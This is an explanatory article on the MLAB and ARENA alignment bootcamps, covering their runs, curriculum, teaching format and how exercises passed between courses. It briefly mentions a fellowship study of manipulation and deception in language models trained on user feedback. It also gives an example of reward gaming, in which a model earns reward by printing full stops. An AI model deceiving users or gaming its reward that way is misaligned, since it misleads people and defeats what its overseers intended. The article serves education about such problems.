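# Redwood Research's MLAB bootcamp and its descendant ARENA

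## What MLAB and ARENA are, and when they ran

The Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) was a three-week, full-time programming course for people interested in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Redwood Research, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, ran it twice, in January and August 2022. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a London course of four to six weeks with much the same purpose, and its opening chapter builds on MLAB's exercises. It had run eight times by mid-2026. Both courses belong to AI safety, the wider effort to prevent harm from AI, but they mostly teach machine learning engineering.

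### Machine learning engineering, and why alignment groups wanted it

Most software follows rules that a programmer wrote. In machine learning, the programmer instead builds a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A computer adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. At each step, it runs some examples through the network, measures the error as a single number (the loss), calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient), and moves every weight a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. One step replaces the weights w with w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss, ∇L(w) is the gradient and η is the step size. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

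Machine learning engineering is the practical work around this loop. An engineer writes the network in a library such as PyTorch, feeds it data, spreads the computation over several processors when one isn't enough, and tracks down bugs. Debugging takes much of the time because a network with a mistake in its code will often still train, but badly and without an error message.

Alignment research needs the same work when it involves real models. OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, and alignment groups increasingly wanted to run experiments on models like it. To find out which computations inside a model produce a given answer, a researcher has to load the model, record the numbers that pass through it, change some of them and run it again. BlueDot Impact's later guide for software engineers, *I'm an experienced SWE*, gives more everyday examples: checking whether a safety technique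 that works on one company's model also works on another's, or repeating a published experiment with one variable changed. Research code is messy, and reproducing an old result often requires debugging.

Alignment groups did not have enough people who could do this. In April 2022 Callum McDougall, who later founded ARENA, posted a survey on the problem, Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC's *Skilling-up in ML Engineering for Alignment*. It distinguished between recruiting people who are already engineers and teaching engineering to people who already care about alignment. MLAB had taken the second approach three months earlier, and ARENA later did the same. O'Rourke and McDougall wrote in *ARENA 2.0* (2023), their report on ARENA's second run, that universities were not filling the gap. Participants had told them that their undergraduate degrees did not cover topics such as the transformer,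 the neural network design behind large language models (LLMs).

None of these skills is specific to alignment. Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* (2022) reports that some participants in the first run were surprised by how little of the main curriculum was about alignment. The organisers replied that alignment research on machine learning systems takes basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general. Graduates can therefore also go into capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. One reader of the 2023 ARENA report suggested that the course had trained "a cohort of potential capabilities researchers". McDougall replied mainly by pointing to selection, saying that the organisers had looked for people who already knew the field and had advertised where such people were likely to see it.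 If the exercises do not separate safety researchers from other engineers, whether graduates work on safety depends a good deal on whom the organisers admit and through which networks they recruit.

### Redwood Research and effective altruism

Redwood does technical research on alignment. In the months between its two bootcamps, it spent much of its time on interpretability, studying which computations inside transformers produce their behaviour. It was also interested in the course as a way to recruit, and hired three participants and three teaching assistants (TAs) from the first run.

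Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many of its members are longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, and AI risk is among its main causes. MLAB had close ties to the movement. In the 2021 announcement *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure said they expected to invite "about 20 technically talented effective altruists". Lightcone, which co-organised the first run, operates LessWrong, a forum where much discussion of alignment takes place. The course was held at Constellation, a shared office for people on longtermist projects, where staff of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy also worked. People who did not plan to work in EA could apply for the second run, but Redwood warned that selection would strongly favour those who wanted to work on alignment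 or other parts of EA.

ARENA, by contrast, asks for applicants who "genuinely care about AI safety" in the call for its ninth run and does not mention effective altruism. It still has ties to the movement, whose own listing of jobs and courses, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, included the ninth run. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy also announced £817,200 for the programme in *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025).

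### Bootcamps and research fellowships

A bootcamp is a short, full-time course that teaches a practical skill mainly through exercises. The format comes from commercial coding schools. Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy, designed MLAB's first curriculum with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, a former App Academy student. Participants spent about eight hours a day on pair programming, in which two people solve an exercise at one computer, in addition to lectures and readings. The exercises were small and came in a fixed order. Shlegeris preferred them to reading papers or replicating whole studies because participants find out much sooner whether their code works.

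ARENA follows this pattern until the last week, when participants do a capstone project, a short piece of research. Anyone can study its exercises online without travelling to London for the course. One participant in the eighth run told ARENA that the main benefit of attending was not speed but that the course "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

In a mentored research fellowship, fellows work on open problems with an experienced researcher, whereas bootcamp exercises already have answers. Some of the fellows' results are published. The best-known fellowship in alignment is MATS, which began as SERI MATS. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022), from SERI MATS, lists obstacles that new researchers face, including a lack of contacts who could lead them to a mentor and a lack of peers to discuss research with. These differ from a lack of programming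 skill. MATS says that one cohort, whose research phase lasted ten weeks, produced a study of manipulation and deception in language models trained on user feedback, and that workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted it. In London, LASR Labs puts fellows into supervised teams of three or four for 13 weeks, and each team has to write a technical paper.

People often do both ARENA and a research fellowship. ARENA alumni have gone on to MATS and LASR, and O'Rourke and McDougall said they were excited about that route. Some people do ARENA second. Eight of the 26 people who completed its eighth run had come from AI safety work or fellowships.

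### The runs from 2022 to 2026

LISA in the table is the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office for safety organisations and training programmes.

| Run | Dates | Place | Length | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLAB1 | 3–22 January 2022 | Constellation, Berkeley | 3 weeks, with an optional fourth | 28 |
| MLAB2 | 15 August–2 September 2022 (as planned) | Constellation, Berkeley | 3 weeks | about 40 planned |
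| ARENA 1.0 | probably late 2022 | uncertain | uncertain | 5 full-time |
| ARENA 2.0 | 22 May–30 June 2023 | WeWork offices, Moorgate, London | 6 weeks | at least 16 |
| ARENA 3.0 | 8 January–2 February 2024 | LISA, London | 4 weeks | 11 |
| ARENA 4.0 | 2 September–4 October 2024 | LISA, London | 5 weeks | 33 |
| ARENA 5.0 | 28 April–30 May 2025 | LISA, London | 5 weeks | 28 |
| ARENA 6.0 | 1 September–3 October 2025 | LISA, London | 5 weeks | 27 |
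| ARENA 7.0 | 5 January–6 February 2026 | LISA, London | 5 weeks | 29 |
| ARENA 8.0 | 25 May–26 June 2026 | LISA, London | 5 weeks | 27 joined, 26 finished |
| ARENA 9.0 | 5 October–6 November 2026 (as scheduled) | LISA, London | 5 weeks | about 30 places |

Both runs of MLAB took place within eight months. The first had 28 participants, though the organisers had planned for about 20, and Redwood said it had far more applicants than places. The figure of about 40 for the second run is what Redwood expected in spring 2022, when it also thought the start might shift by a week; attendance may have differed. There was no third run, and as of September 2025 Redwood stated on its website that it had no plans for one and offered the curriculum on request.

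ARENA 1.0 probably ran in the last months of 2022 or soon after. This estimate is based partly on McDougall's comment under the report on the second run, published in September 2023, that the first had taken place about a year earlier with only five full-time participants. It also draws on McDougall's having attended MLAB2 and then left a job to work on alignment. The earliest call for ARENA applicants among McDougall's posts on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, is from 17 April 2023 and is for the second run. With only five participants, the first may never have had a public call.

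That April call described something much closer to a public programme. ARENA expected 15 to 25 participants and told applicants that the course was comparable to MLAB or WMLB, but longer and with more room for supervised projects. WMLB was the Winter ML Bootcamp in Boston, which McDougall describes in *How ARENA course material gets made* (2024) as an MLAB spin-off from early 2023. At least 16 people attended ARENA 2.0, based on the number who answered the exit survey, but the exact total is uncertain.

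For the third run, in January 2024, ARENA moved into LISA and cut the course to four weeks, with only 11 participants. According to ARENA, the fourth run had three times as many participants, a new team, a rotating group of TAs instead of McDougall throughout, and a new week on LLM evaluations (evals), which test what a language model can do or tends to do. The extra week brought the course to five weeks, and the fifth run, in spring 2025, was the same length. The first week is an optional review of neural networks, so ARENA advertises the course as "4-5 weeks".

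Cohort sizes have hardly changed since then, with 27 participants in ARENA's sixth run and 29 in its seventh. Runs have become more frequent, from two a year in 2024 and 2025 to three scheduled for 2026. Counting the 16 people who answered the survey for ARENA 2.0, about 175 people had joined one of ARENA's eight runs by June 2026. MLAB would have had fewer than 70 participants in total even if its second run had filled every planned place.

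Demand has grown faster than the number of places. ARENA 8.0 drew 571 applications, up from about 370 for the previous run. ARENA publishes an impact report after each cohort, based mainly on participant surveys, and in the ARENA 8.0 report the organisers wrote that they wanted to scale up in the near future. The call for ARENA 9.0 again offered around 30 places, with broadly the same structure.

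MLAB ran twice, but McDougall wrote in 2024 that MLAB's exercises were still the basis for most of ARENA's first chapter. How much of Redwood's course remains in what ARENA teaches now, and what have people who took either course gone on to do? Does ARENA still depend on the effective altruism networks in which MLAB began, or have its later cohorts come more from ordinary careers in software and machine learning?

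## What MLAB taught and how it was taught

In May 2022, Redwood Research published a rough schedule of the first run of MLAB while advertising the second. The three main weeks covered seventeen topics. For most of them, participants wrote their own version of something engineers normally import ready-made, such as a network layer, a training algorithm or a whole language model.

### Arrays, image networks and optimisers

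Participants prepared by practising array programming in PyTorch. An array, which PyTorch calls a tensor, is a grid of numbers with any number of dimensions. A batch of 32 colour images, each 224 pixels square, fits in one array of shape 32 × 3 × 224 × 224 (the 3 is for red, green and blue), and a single line of code can brighten them all. This is far faster than a loop that handles one number at a time. The hard part is keeping track of shapes, because PyTorch stretches arrays of different shapes to match where it can. Subtracting a row of 32 numbers from a column of 32 numbers gives a 32 × 32 grid instead of 32 differences, with no error message.

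In the first exercise of week 1, which involved no neural networks, participants wrote a renderer, a program that turns a description of a three-dimensional scene into a picture. Rio P, announcing a two-week version of MLAB in Oxford, lists a simple raytracer as that course's first exercise. A raytracer draws an imaginary line from the camera through each pixel and calculates which surface the line meets first. If the scene consists of triangles, each pairing of a line with a triangle gives a small set of linear equations. A 100 × 100 pixel picture of 1,000 triangles has ten million such pairs. An ordinary Python loop would take a long time to solve all the equations, but PyTorch can solve them in one batch. Mistakes are easy to notice because they spoil the picture.

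Participants next built a ResNet, a network that classifies images. Its main layers are convolutions, which slide small grids of weights across the image and produce a large number wherever the local pattern matches the weights. The layers are grouped into blocks, and each block outputs x + f(x), where x is its input and f(x) is what its layers compute. Adding the input makes very deep networks easier to train. Participants wrote every layer themselves and then loaded weights that someone else had trained.

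Loading trained weights is a strict test of the code, because correct code gives the same outputs as the original network, apart from rounding. A newly built network has random weights, so its outputs are nonsense whether or not the code is right. Training it may not reveal a bug either, since a network with a bug often still trains, only less well. With trained weights, an error in one layer changes the input to every later layer and makes the final labels wrong. The learner can then run both networks on the same image and compare them layer by layer to find where the outputs first differ.

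For this to work, the new network's parts need the same names and shapes as the original's. rrampage's *Arena stuff* (2024), a learner's answers to ARENA exercises, includes the instruction to name a layer's fields "weight" and "bias" to match PyTorch. The test does not catch mistakes in how the code sets the network's starting values, because loading weights overwrites those values, or in how it calculates gradients, because classifying an image does not require them. O'Rourke and McDougall kept the exercise in ARENA's second run.

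Participants then applied interpretability techniques to the ResNet. A common technique for image networks is to hold the weights fixed and use gradients to change the image until a chosen unit responds strongly. The resulting image gives a clue to what the unit detects. The technique also shows that a program can calculate gradients for any number that affects the result, including the pixel values of an image.

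The work on optimisers started from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which runs the basic training loop on a small random batch of examples at each step. A common variant adds momentum by keeping a running total v. At each step, it replaces v with 0.9v + g, where g is the new gradient, and moves the weights by the step size times v. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the steps grow to up to ten times their original length. Participants wrote several optimisers and searched on remote machines for good hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the step size, that an engineer chooses and training does not adjust.

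### The backpropagation exercise

For the last compulsory topic of the week, participants built a simple clone of part of PyTorch. The exercise was mainly meant to teach backpropagation, the method for calculating the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight. Participants wrote the code behind `loss.backward()`, the single call engineers normally use to get all the gradients.

A very small model is enough to show the method. It has one weight w and one bias b, and it predicts wx + b for an input x. The right answer is y, and the loss is the squared error:

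L = (wx + b − y)²

Let w = 2, x = 3, b = 1 and y = 5. The program calculates the loss in four operations and stores the result of each. It then works back from the loss to fill in the last column.

| Stored result | Operation | Value | Gradient of L with respect to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | w × x | 6 | 4 |
| s | p + b | 7 | 4 |
| r | s − y | 2 | 4 |
| L | r² | 4 | 1 |

The gradient of L with respect to itself is 1. The derivative of r² is 2r, which is 4 here, so the gradient for r is 1 × 4 = 4. Subtracting y leaves the gradient unchanged, so s also gets 4. Addition passes the same gradient to both inputs, so p and b each get 4. Multiplication gives each input the incoming gradient times the other input, so w gets 4 × 3 = 12.

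This is the chain rule from calculus, applied one operation at a time. Stanford lecture slides from 2026 summarise it as "upstream × local", meaning the gradient arriving from later in the calculation multiplied by the derivative of the operation itself. Each operation needs only those two quantities, however large the network is, so a few dozen short rules are enough for very complicated models.

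With a learning rate (the step size) of 0.01, one training step gives w = 2 − 0.01 × 12 = 1.88 and b = 1 − 0.01 × 4 = 0.96. The prediction falls from 7 to 6.6 and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56. A learner can check the gradient without calculus by raising w from 2 to 2.001 and recalculating the loss. The loss rises by about 0.012, which is 12 times the change in w.

To do this automatically, the program must keep a record of its calculations. Redwood shares MLAB's own files only on request, but ARENA's first chapter, which builds on them, has a public version of the exercise. In a completed copy posted by rrampage, every calculated value that may need a gradient has a record called a recipe. The recipe holds the function that produced the value, the function's inputs, and links to the values those inputs came from, called parents. For p in the example, the function is multiplication, the inputs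 are 2 and 3, and the parents are w and x. Values the programmer supplied directly, such as w and b, have no recipe.

A separate table lists a backward rule for each function and each of its inputs. When someone calls `backward`, the program follows the links from L to find every value that contributed to it. It sorts these values so that each one comes before its parents, here L, r, s, p and then w. For each value in turn, it looks up the backward rule for each parent, applies it, and adds the result to that parent's running total. When it reaches a value with no recipe, it stores the total if the programmer has marked that value as one to train.

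The totals matter because a calculation can use the same value twice. Suppose the learner had written the last operation as r × r instead of r². The multiplication rule then gives r a gradient of 2 for each appearance, and the correct gradient is their sum, 4. Code that overwrites the first 2 with the second gives gradients of 6 and 2 for w and b, half of what they should be. The loss would still fall, but to 3.24 instead of 2.56, so someone who watched only the loss might never notice the mistake. ARENA's version has an automatic test for this case. The sorting is needed for a similar reason. If two later results both depend on a value, the program has to process both before it passes that value's gradient further back.

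The example also shows why engineers search for hyperparameters. Each step multiplies the error r by 1 − 20η, where η is the learning rate. At 0.05, the error disappears in one step. At 0.1, it alternates between 2 and −2, and the loss stays at 4. At 0.2, the first step changes the error from 2 to −6 and raises the loss from 4 to 36. The 20 comes from 2(x² + 1), so larger inputs need smaller learning rates. A real network has no simple formula like this, so engineers try several learning rates and compare the results.

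Real networks do the same calculation on arrays, which sometimes requires summing gradients. If the program adds a single bias to the predictions for 100 examples, the bias affects all 100, so its gradient is the sum of 100 separate gradients. Learners write a function that does this and returns an array of the original shape.

Week 1 also had an optional day on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming graphics processors (GPUs). Participants wrote kernels, small programs that run many times in parallel on a GPU, and saw how close they could get to the speed of PyTorch's kernels.

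### Building and training transformers

Week 2 covered transformers. Participants built BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, and loaded the real trained weights into it. They then built GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3, which continues a text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Both models depend on attention, which lets the calculation for one token use information from others. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies a token's query with every token's key to get scores, divides them by the square root of d, the length of the lists, and converts them into proportions that add to 1. The token's output is the average of all the values, weighted by those proportions. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. Unlike BERT, GPT-2 also blocks every token from using later ones, because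 those include the word it is supposed to predict. A participant who had finished BERT therefore already had most of the parts for GPT-2.

Loading trained weights tests a learner's code better than training from scratch. If a learner forgets to divide the attention scores by √d, which is 8 in the standard BERT model, the scores come out eight times too large, but the program still runs. A network trained with this mistake could partly compensate by learning smaller weights. The real BERT's weights are already fixed, so the model predicts masked words badly.

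With GPT-2, participants also implemented beam search, which builds a continuation by keeping several of the most probable candidate sequences at each step. The simplest method takes only the most probable token at each step, so it can miss a more probable sequence. For example, the first token might be A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best second token might have probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. The simplest method chooses A and ends with a sequence of probability 0.30. A beam search that keeps two candidates finds the sequence that starts with B, which has probability 0.36. The early plan from Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure also mentioned nucleus sampling, which picks a token at random from the smallest group whose probabilities together reach a chosen total, such as 0.9.

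Participants then fine-tuned both models, using the same loop of loss, gradient and step as before but starting from the existing weights and training on a smaller set of data. They trained BERT to sort texts into categories, which normally requires a new final layer, and GPT-2 to continue one particular kind of text, which requires no change to the model. The week also included interpretability on GPT-2 and a first method of training on several processors, called data-parallel training. Each processor holds a full copy of the model, calculates gradients on its own share of the batch, and averages them with the other processors' gradients. If the shares are equal in size, the average equals the gradient for the whole batch.

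### Parallel training, reinforcement learning and projects

Data parallelism fails when the model is too big for one processor, and week 3 began with two ways around this. Pipeline parallelism puts the early layers on one processor and the later layers on another. The second processor is idle until the first finishes, so engineers cut each batch into small pieces and feed them through one after another. Tensor parallelism splits a single layer, and each processor multiplies by part of the layer's weights. This leaves less idle time but requires the processors to exchange results much more often.

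The course then covered reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding the outcomes of its actions. Participants implemented a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the total future reward of each possible action. Its training target is the reward just received plus a discounted estimate for the best next action, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), so the network trains partly on its own estimates. Participants also implemented policy gradients, which raise the probability of actions that led to high rewards without needing those estimates.

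After that they applied RL to language models, with each token as an action and a score for the finished text as the reward. This exercise relates closely to a central worry in alignment, which is that a designer can reward the wrong thing even when the code has no bugs. If the reward counts full stops, for example, a model can score very well by printing a line of them.

The November 2021 plan included none of this RL. It gave week 3 to running experiments on transformers, including setting up a training system, adding diagnostics and analysing the results. In Redwood's later description, the week ended with more transformer interpretability and an optional day on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The Alignment Research Center, which also worked from Constellation, set out ELK as the problem of getting a model to report information it holds when people cannot check the answer.

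Week 4 was optional and included final projects and question sessions with alignment researchers. The projects were the only part of the course in which participants chose their own problem. Many participants had to return to university or other commitments during January, so the organisers let them leave early.

Rio P's timetable for the Oxford bootcamp lists one day each for the raytracer, the ResNet and the backpropagation framework, one for building GPT and generating text from it, three for transformer interpretability and two for RL. To fit the material into two weeks, the organisers left out BERT and parallel training. Most exercises needed only a CPU, though a GPU was preferred for the ResNet, the hyperparameter search and text generation.

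### The working day

Participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, five days a week, or six with the optional day, and also had lectures and readings. Redwood strongly advised them not to take on anything else during the course. It also warned that not everyone would finish each day's exercises, and said it preferred deep understanding to complete coverage. In the first run, the organisers supplied desktop computers with the software already installed, so participants did not lose days to setup, a common problem. TAs either already knew the material or had a month free before the course to study all of it.

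Shlegeris had learned and taught this way at App Academy. In *App Academy interview with Buck Shlegeris* (2014), published by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation within effective altruism, he said he knew very few people who could learn as effectively alone as he had there. Working in pairs meant that "you can't slack off", and a TA was available when a pair got stuck. He said that without someone who knows the material well, people waste a lot of time failing to work things out. He was a TA at the school at the time, so he was not a neutral judge, but he also said he had gained less than most students because he could already program.

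MLAB was much shorter than App Academy, whose students worked at least 60 hours a week for 12 weeks, or more than 700 hours. MLAB's three main weeks had between 120 and 144 hours of pair programming. App Academy could take philosophy graduates and teach them to code from near the beginning, whereas MLAB admitted people who were already strong programmers. Shlegeris put down a $3,000 deposit at App Academy, but almost all of its students paid 18% of their first year's salary instead of tuition, so the school's income depended heavily on graduates finding work. MLAB was free, and Redwood covered travel, housing and food.

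### The case for small exercises

Shlegeris preferred small exercises because they give faster feedback than reading papers or trying to reproduce a whole published result, which is how many people enter machine learning research. Someone who has only read about attention may think they understand it, but writing an attention layer and running a test would show them within minutes whether they do.

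Reproducing a paper gives feedback late and in a form that is hard to use. Suppose a replication has ten parts and a learner has a 90% chance of getting each one right. The chance that all ten are right is about 35%. Otherwise the final result is wrong, and the cause could be the data, the model, the optimiser, the settings or a detail the paper left out. If the learner tests each part before starting the next, any failure probably comes from the part being tested.

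A drawback of this method is that the course designer does much of the thinking by choosing the problem, splitting it into parts and writing the tests. Researchers have to do all of that themselves, and a replication at least gives them practice in working out why a large system fails. MLAB left this kind of work mainly to the optional fourth week. Shlegeris acknowledged that his slightly unusual views about machine learning research had probably influenced his choice of method, though he said many of the researchers he had talked to mostly agreed with him.

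In the survey at the end of the first run, many participants said they were surprised by how much they enjoyed the focus on implementing things, and people generally found the course more useful than they had expected. Redwood ran the survey itself and published only the highlights, and there was no comparison group that spent the three weeks studying papers instead. The survey is good evidence that people enjoyed the course, but only weak evidence that they learned faster than they would have with another method.

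Two people also praised MLAB in later discussions on the EA Forum. Beth Barnes of ARC Evals, a group that tested the abilities of AI models, called it the "best teaching/learning experience I've had by a fairly wide margin", while noting a close social connection to Redwood. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who took part in the summer of 2022, was impressed by the quality but got only "a moderate amount" out of it, and would have gained much more a year or two earlier. Shlegeris had guessed that the course would be useful even to experienced people, and several participants in the first run who had worried about knowing too much said that it was. Nanda's experience suggests that the benefit shrinks as people learn more but does not disappear.

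### How little of the course was about alignment

The schedule shows that the main curriculum contained little alignment, which surprised some participants. Of the seventeen topics in the three main weeks, three were interpretability, and only the optional ELK day was directly about an alignment problem. The rest could have come from a general machine learning course. For example, *Machine Problem*, a 2026 University of Illinois assignment unrelated to alignment, has students write much the same backpropagation program as MLAB's participants did.

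Shlegeris replied that this was deliberate. He argued that alignment research takes basically the same skills, so people might as well study machine learning systems directly and apply what they learn to alignment projects afterwards. He made an exception for interpretability, which he thought was a good way to learn how the systems work and useful for many kinds of research. He added that participants had question sessions with alignment researchers and talked about alignment a good deal outside the exercises.

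The reply is convincing about engineering skill, since a person who cannot load a model and record what happens inside it will struggle with most experiments. It is less convincing about the choice of which experiments to run, because someone can implement policy gradients perfectly without asking whether the reward measures what people want. Shlegeris's approach works best if participants already know the main arguments about AI risk or pick them up in conversation. That was a reasonable expectation at Constellation in 2022, with a group chosen largely for its interest in the subject, but it would be riskier for a course that recruited more widely.

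ML for Good drew on both MLAB and ARENA for its bootcamp for beginners in machine learning. On its course page, *ML4G 2.0*, it describes those two programmes as mainly about engineering and promises many more workshops on strategy, governance and the concepts of AI safety. Redwood kept to its approach for MLAB's second run, planning more systematic teaching of transformer interpretability, based on its own recent research, and possibly more mathematics.

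## How MLAB's exercises and format passed to ARENA and other courses

Redwood Research did not publish MLAB's exercises and later shared them only on request. When Redwood advertised the second run in May 2022, one reader asked for the files to study alone, and another was thinking of running an unofficial version in Finland. A third reader asked for them in July, then added that the material was not public. People who had taken the course, including Callum McDougall, nonetheless used its exercises to teach others.

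### From MLAB2 to the first ARENA

Before attending MLAB, McDougall used the April 2022 survey for Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC to ask whether people would value bootcamps or online courses, and to look for volunteers to help develop any programme that resulted.

After MLAB2 that August, McDougall quit a job to work on alignment full time, though not yet ready to apply for full-time roles in the field. In the discussion under O'Rourke and McDougall's 2023 report, McDougall cited this as an example of how the contacts, motivation and sense of community people get from a bootcamp matter as well as the skills they learn.

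ARENA began soon after MLAB2. *ARENA-work*, the public log of a participant, Rushing, dates a virtual ARENA programme to October to December 2022, about a month later. It is unclear whether the first run's five full-time participants also worked online. Rushing started by building convolutions and a 34-layer ResNet from scratch, as MLAB's participants had done in their first week, then moved on to a transformer, optimisers, scaling laws and reinforcement learning.

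Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a model's loss falls as its size, data and computing power grow. They do not appear in Redwood's schedule for MLAB. ARENA may have taken them from the deep learning curriculum of Jacob Hilton, an alignment researcher. O'Rourke and McDougall name that curriculum and MLAB as inspirations for ARENA's first run. For the second run, they list Hilton's curriculum, MLAB and feedback from ARENA 1.0 as sources.

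### Which exercises came from MLAB

The clearest credit to MLAB is in *How ARENA course material gets made*, where McDougall credits MLAB's exercises as the basis for most of the first chapter. This must mean Chapter 0, the five days on fundamentals, because McDougall thanks other people for the transformer and RL chapters. The front page of O'Rourke and McDougall's code repository for ARENA 2.0 summarises the exercises in each chapter but doesn't credit MLAB.

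That chapter closely matches MLAB's first week, with exercises on the ResNet, optimisers, hyperparameter searches and backpropagation. The match and McDougall's credit together make it very likely that all four exercises come from MLAB. The match alone would be weaker evidence, because many machine learning courses teach the same things.

Ray tracing is better evidence that ARENA drew on MLAB's exercises, since few courses on neural networks begin with computer graphics. MLAB's participants wrote a renderer as their first exercise. More than four years later, *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (Kaieda, 2026) lists ray tracing in ARENA's Chapter 0 as of August 2026.

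One later exercise, also linked to Redwood, uses a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". McDougall mentions that Redwood had already studied this model. The exercise is not on Redwood's public schedule, though it could have been part of MLAB's interpretability days.

In the rest of their material, the two courses share topics but not necessarily code. Both had participants build GPT-2, but McDougall credits Neel Nanda's open notebooks as the basis for several sections of ARENA's transformer chapter. Both taught deep Q-networks and policy gradients, but these are standard in RL courses, and McDougall credits David Quarel with work on many of ARENA's RL sections. Comparing the two courses' files would show whether particular exercises share code. Redwood has its own copy of the MLAB files, and there appears to be another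 on GitHub, linked from a listing of one learner's MLAB solutions on ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software.

### What ARENA 2.0 kept, dropped and added

ARENA 2.0 had 24 days of exercises and another six days planned for projects. MLAB's three main weeks had 15 days, or 18 including optional days. In the table, "not listed" means a topic is missing from ARENA's public outlines, although part of it may have survived in another exercise.

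| Topic | MLAB | ARENA 2.0 | Change and likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrays | PyTorch practice, then a renderer | PyTorch basics | Kept from MLAB |
| Image networks | ResNet with trained weights, then interpretability on it | ResNet with trained weights, then fine-tuning | ResNet kept from MLAB; image interpretability not listed |
| Optimisers and hyperparameters | Several optimisers and remote searches | The same topics, with a tool for recording experiments | Kept from MLAB |
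| Backpropagation | A simple clone of part of PyTorch | Participants' own backpropagation code | Kept from MLAB |
| BERT | Built and fine-tuned | Not listed | Dropped |
| GPT-2 | Built and fine-tuned, with beam search | Built, trained and sampled from | Kept; MLAB or Nanda's notebooks |
| Interpretability of language models | Parts of weeks 2 and 3 | Much of an eight-day chapter | Expanded, mainly from Nanda's material and published papers |
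| Reinforcement learning | DQN, policy gradients, RL on language models | Seven days, adding simpler methods, PPO and RLHF | Expanded; Quarel worked on many sections |
| Training on several processors | Data, pipeline and tensor parallelism | Four days, adding ready-made libraries | Kept as a topic; source of the exercises uncertain |
| CUDA kernels | Optional day | Introduction to GPUs; kernels not listed | Probably dropped |
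| Eliciting latent knowledge | Optional day | Not listed | Dropped |
| Projects | Optional fourth week | Six-day capstone | Made part of the main course |

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that limits how much the model changes at each update. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model that predicts which answers people prefer.

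Interpretability was the largest addition. Participants used TransformerLens, Nanda's library for inspecting the computations inside a transformer, and could choose a project on indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, GPT-2 has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers had traced which parts of the model produce the right name.

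McDougall first heard about IOI in a talk at MLAB2 and later explained it to participants at WMLB, the MLAB spin-off in Boston. The exercises started from one of Nanda's demonstration notebooks. McDougall reproduced the paper's main results over a weekend, writing explanations along the way, and then broke the code into exercises.

The hardest part was path patching, which means replacing the signal that one part of a model sends to another with the signal from a different sentence, and measuring how the output changes. It has many variants, some complicated, so McDougall made the simplest one the first exercise. For another set, on how networks pack many concepts into few dimensions, McDougall found a useful calculation inside a plotting function and made it a separate exercise. Wherever McDougall had got stuck, the exercise was likely to include a hint. ARENA's participants thus got material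 from Nanda and from research papers in MLAB's format, as small pieces of code in a fixed order.

The chapters that moved away from this form were rated lower. In the exit survey, the median rating for well-structured material was 9 out of 10 for transformers and interpretability, 6 for RL and 5 for training at scale. Participants who had most wanted to learn RLHF or training at scale said that ready-made libraries hid the details and that they would have preferred to build more from first principles. O'Rourke and McDougall planned to make that change next time. They also thought the last two chapters scored lower because fewer people had tested them, so the ratings only modestly support MLAB's method.

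### How the teaching format changed

ARENA kept most of MLAB's routine. Its April 2023 call for applicants described short readings in the morning, followed by pair programming on structured exercises with TAs available. Classes ran from 9 to 5 on weekdays, a little lighter than MLAB's schedule.

MLAB's TAs had to master the whole course, but ARENA let TAs sign up for single chapters. It also offered a mixed role in which people who knew some chapters well could teach those and study the others.

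The bigger change was that participants chose more of their work themselves. In ARENA 2.0, only four of the eight days on transformers and interpretability were compulsory, and participants picked from a range of exercises on the other four. The capstone was part of the main course, unlike MLAB's optional final projects. By the fifth run, in 2025, ARENA was encouraging participants to replicate a research paper in the last week. This fits Shlegeris's preference for starting with small exercises, since participants had already done several weeks of them by then.

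Redwood wanted strong programmers who were comfortable with about a year of university-level applied mathematics, and ARENA used almost the same words in the entry requirements for its second and fifth runs. Redwood added that applicants needed to know eigenvalues and basic vector calculus, and be able to pick up Jacobian matrices, which hold the derivative of every output with respect to every input. For the fifth run, ARENA also hoped for some experience with machine learning libraries.

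### Courses that copied MLAB

ARENA was one of several courses that grew out of MLAB within about a year. In January 2023, Nathan Barnard, Joe Hardie, Quratul Zainab and Hannah Erlebach ran a camp in Cambridge, England, with the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, using material from MLAB's first two weeks. They wanted people with strong quantitative skills but little or no machine learning experience. They preferred programming experience but didn't require it. They referred North American applicants to a winter bootcamp run by the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), evidently WMLB, where McDougall taught IOI.

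The Cambridge hub ran a second camp, CaMLAB, from 26 March to 8 April 2023. The organiser's post, *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* (hannah, 2023), gives a ten-day timetable much like the Oxford bootcamp's. The January camp had drawn 125 applicants for 20 places. Its participants rated it highly, and 94% estimated that it was a better use of their time than what they would otherwise have done.

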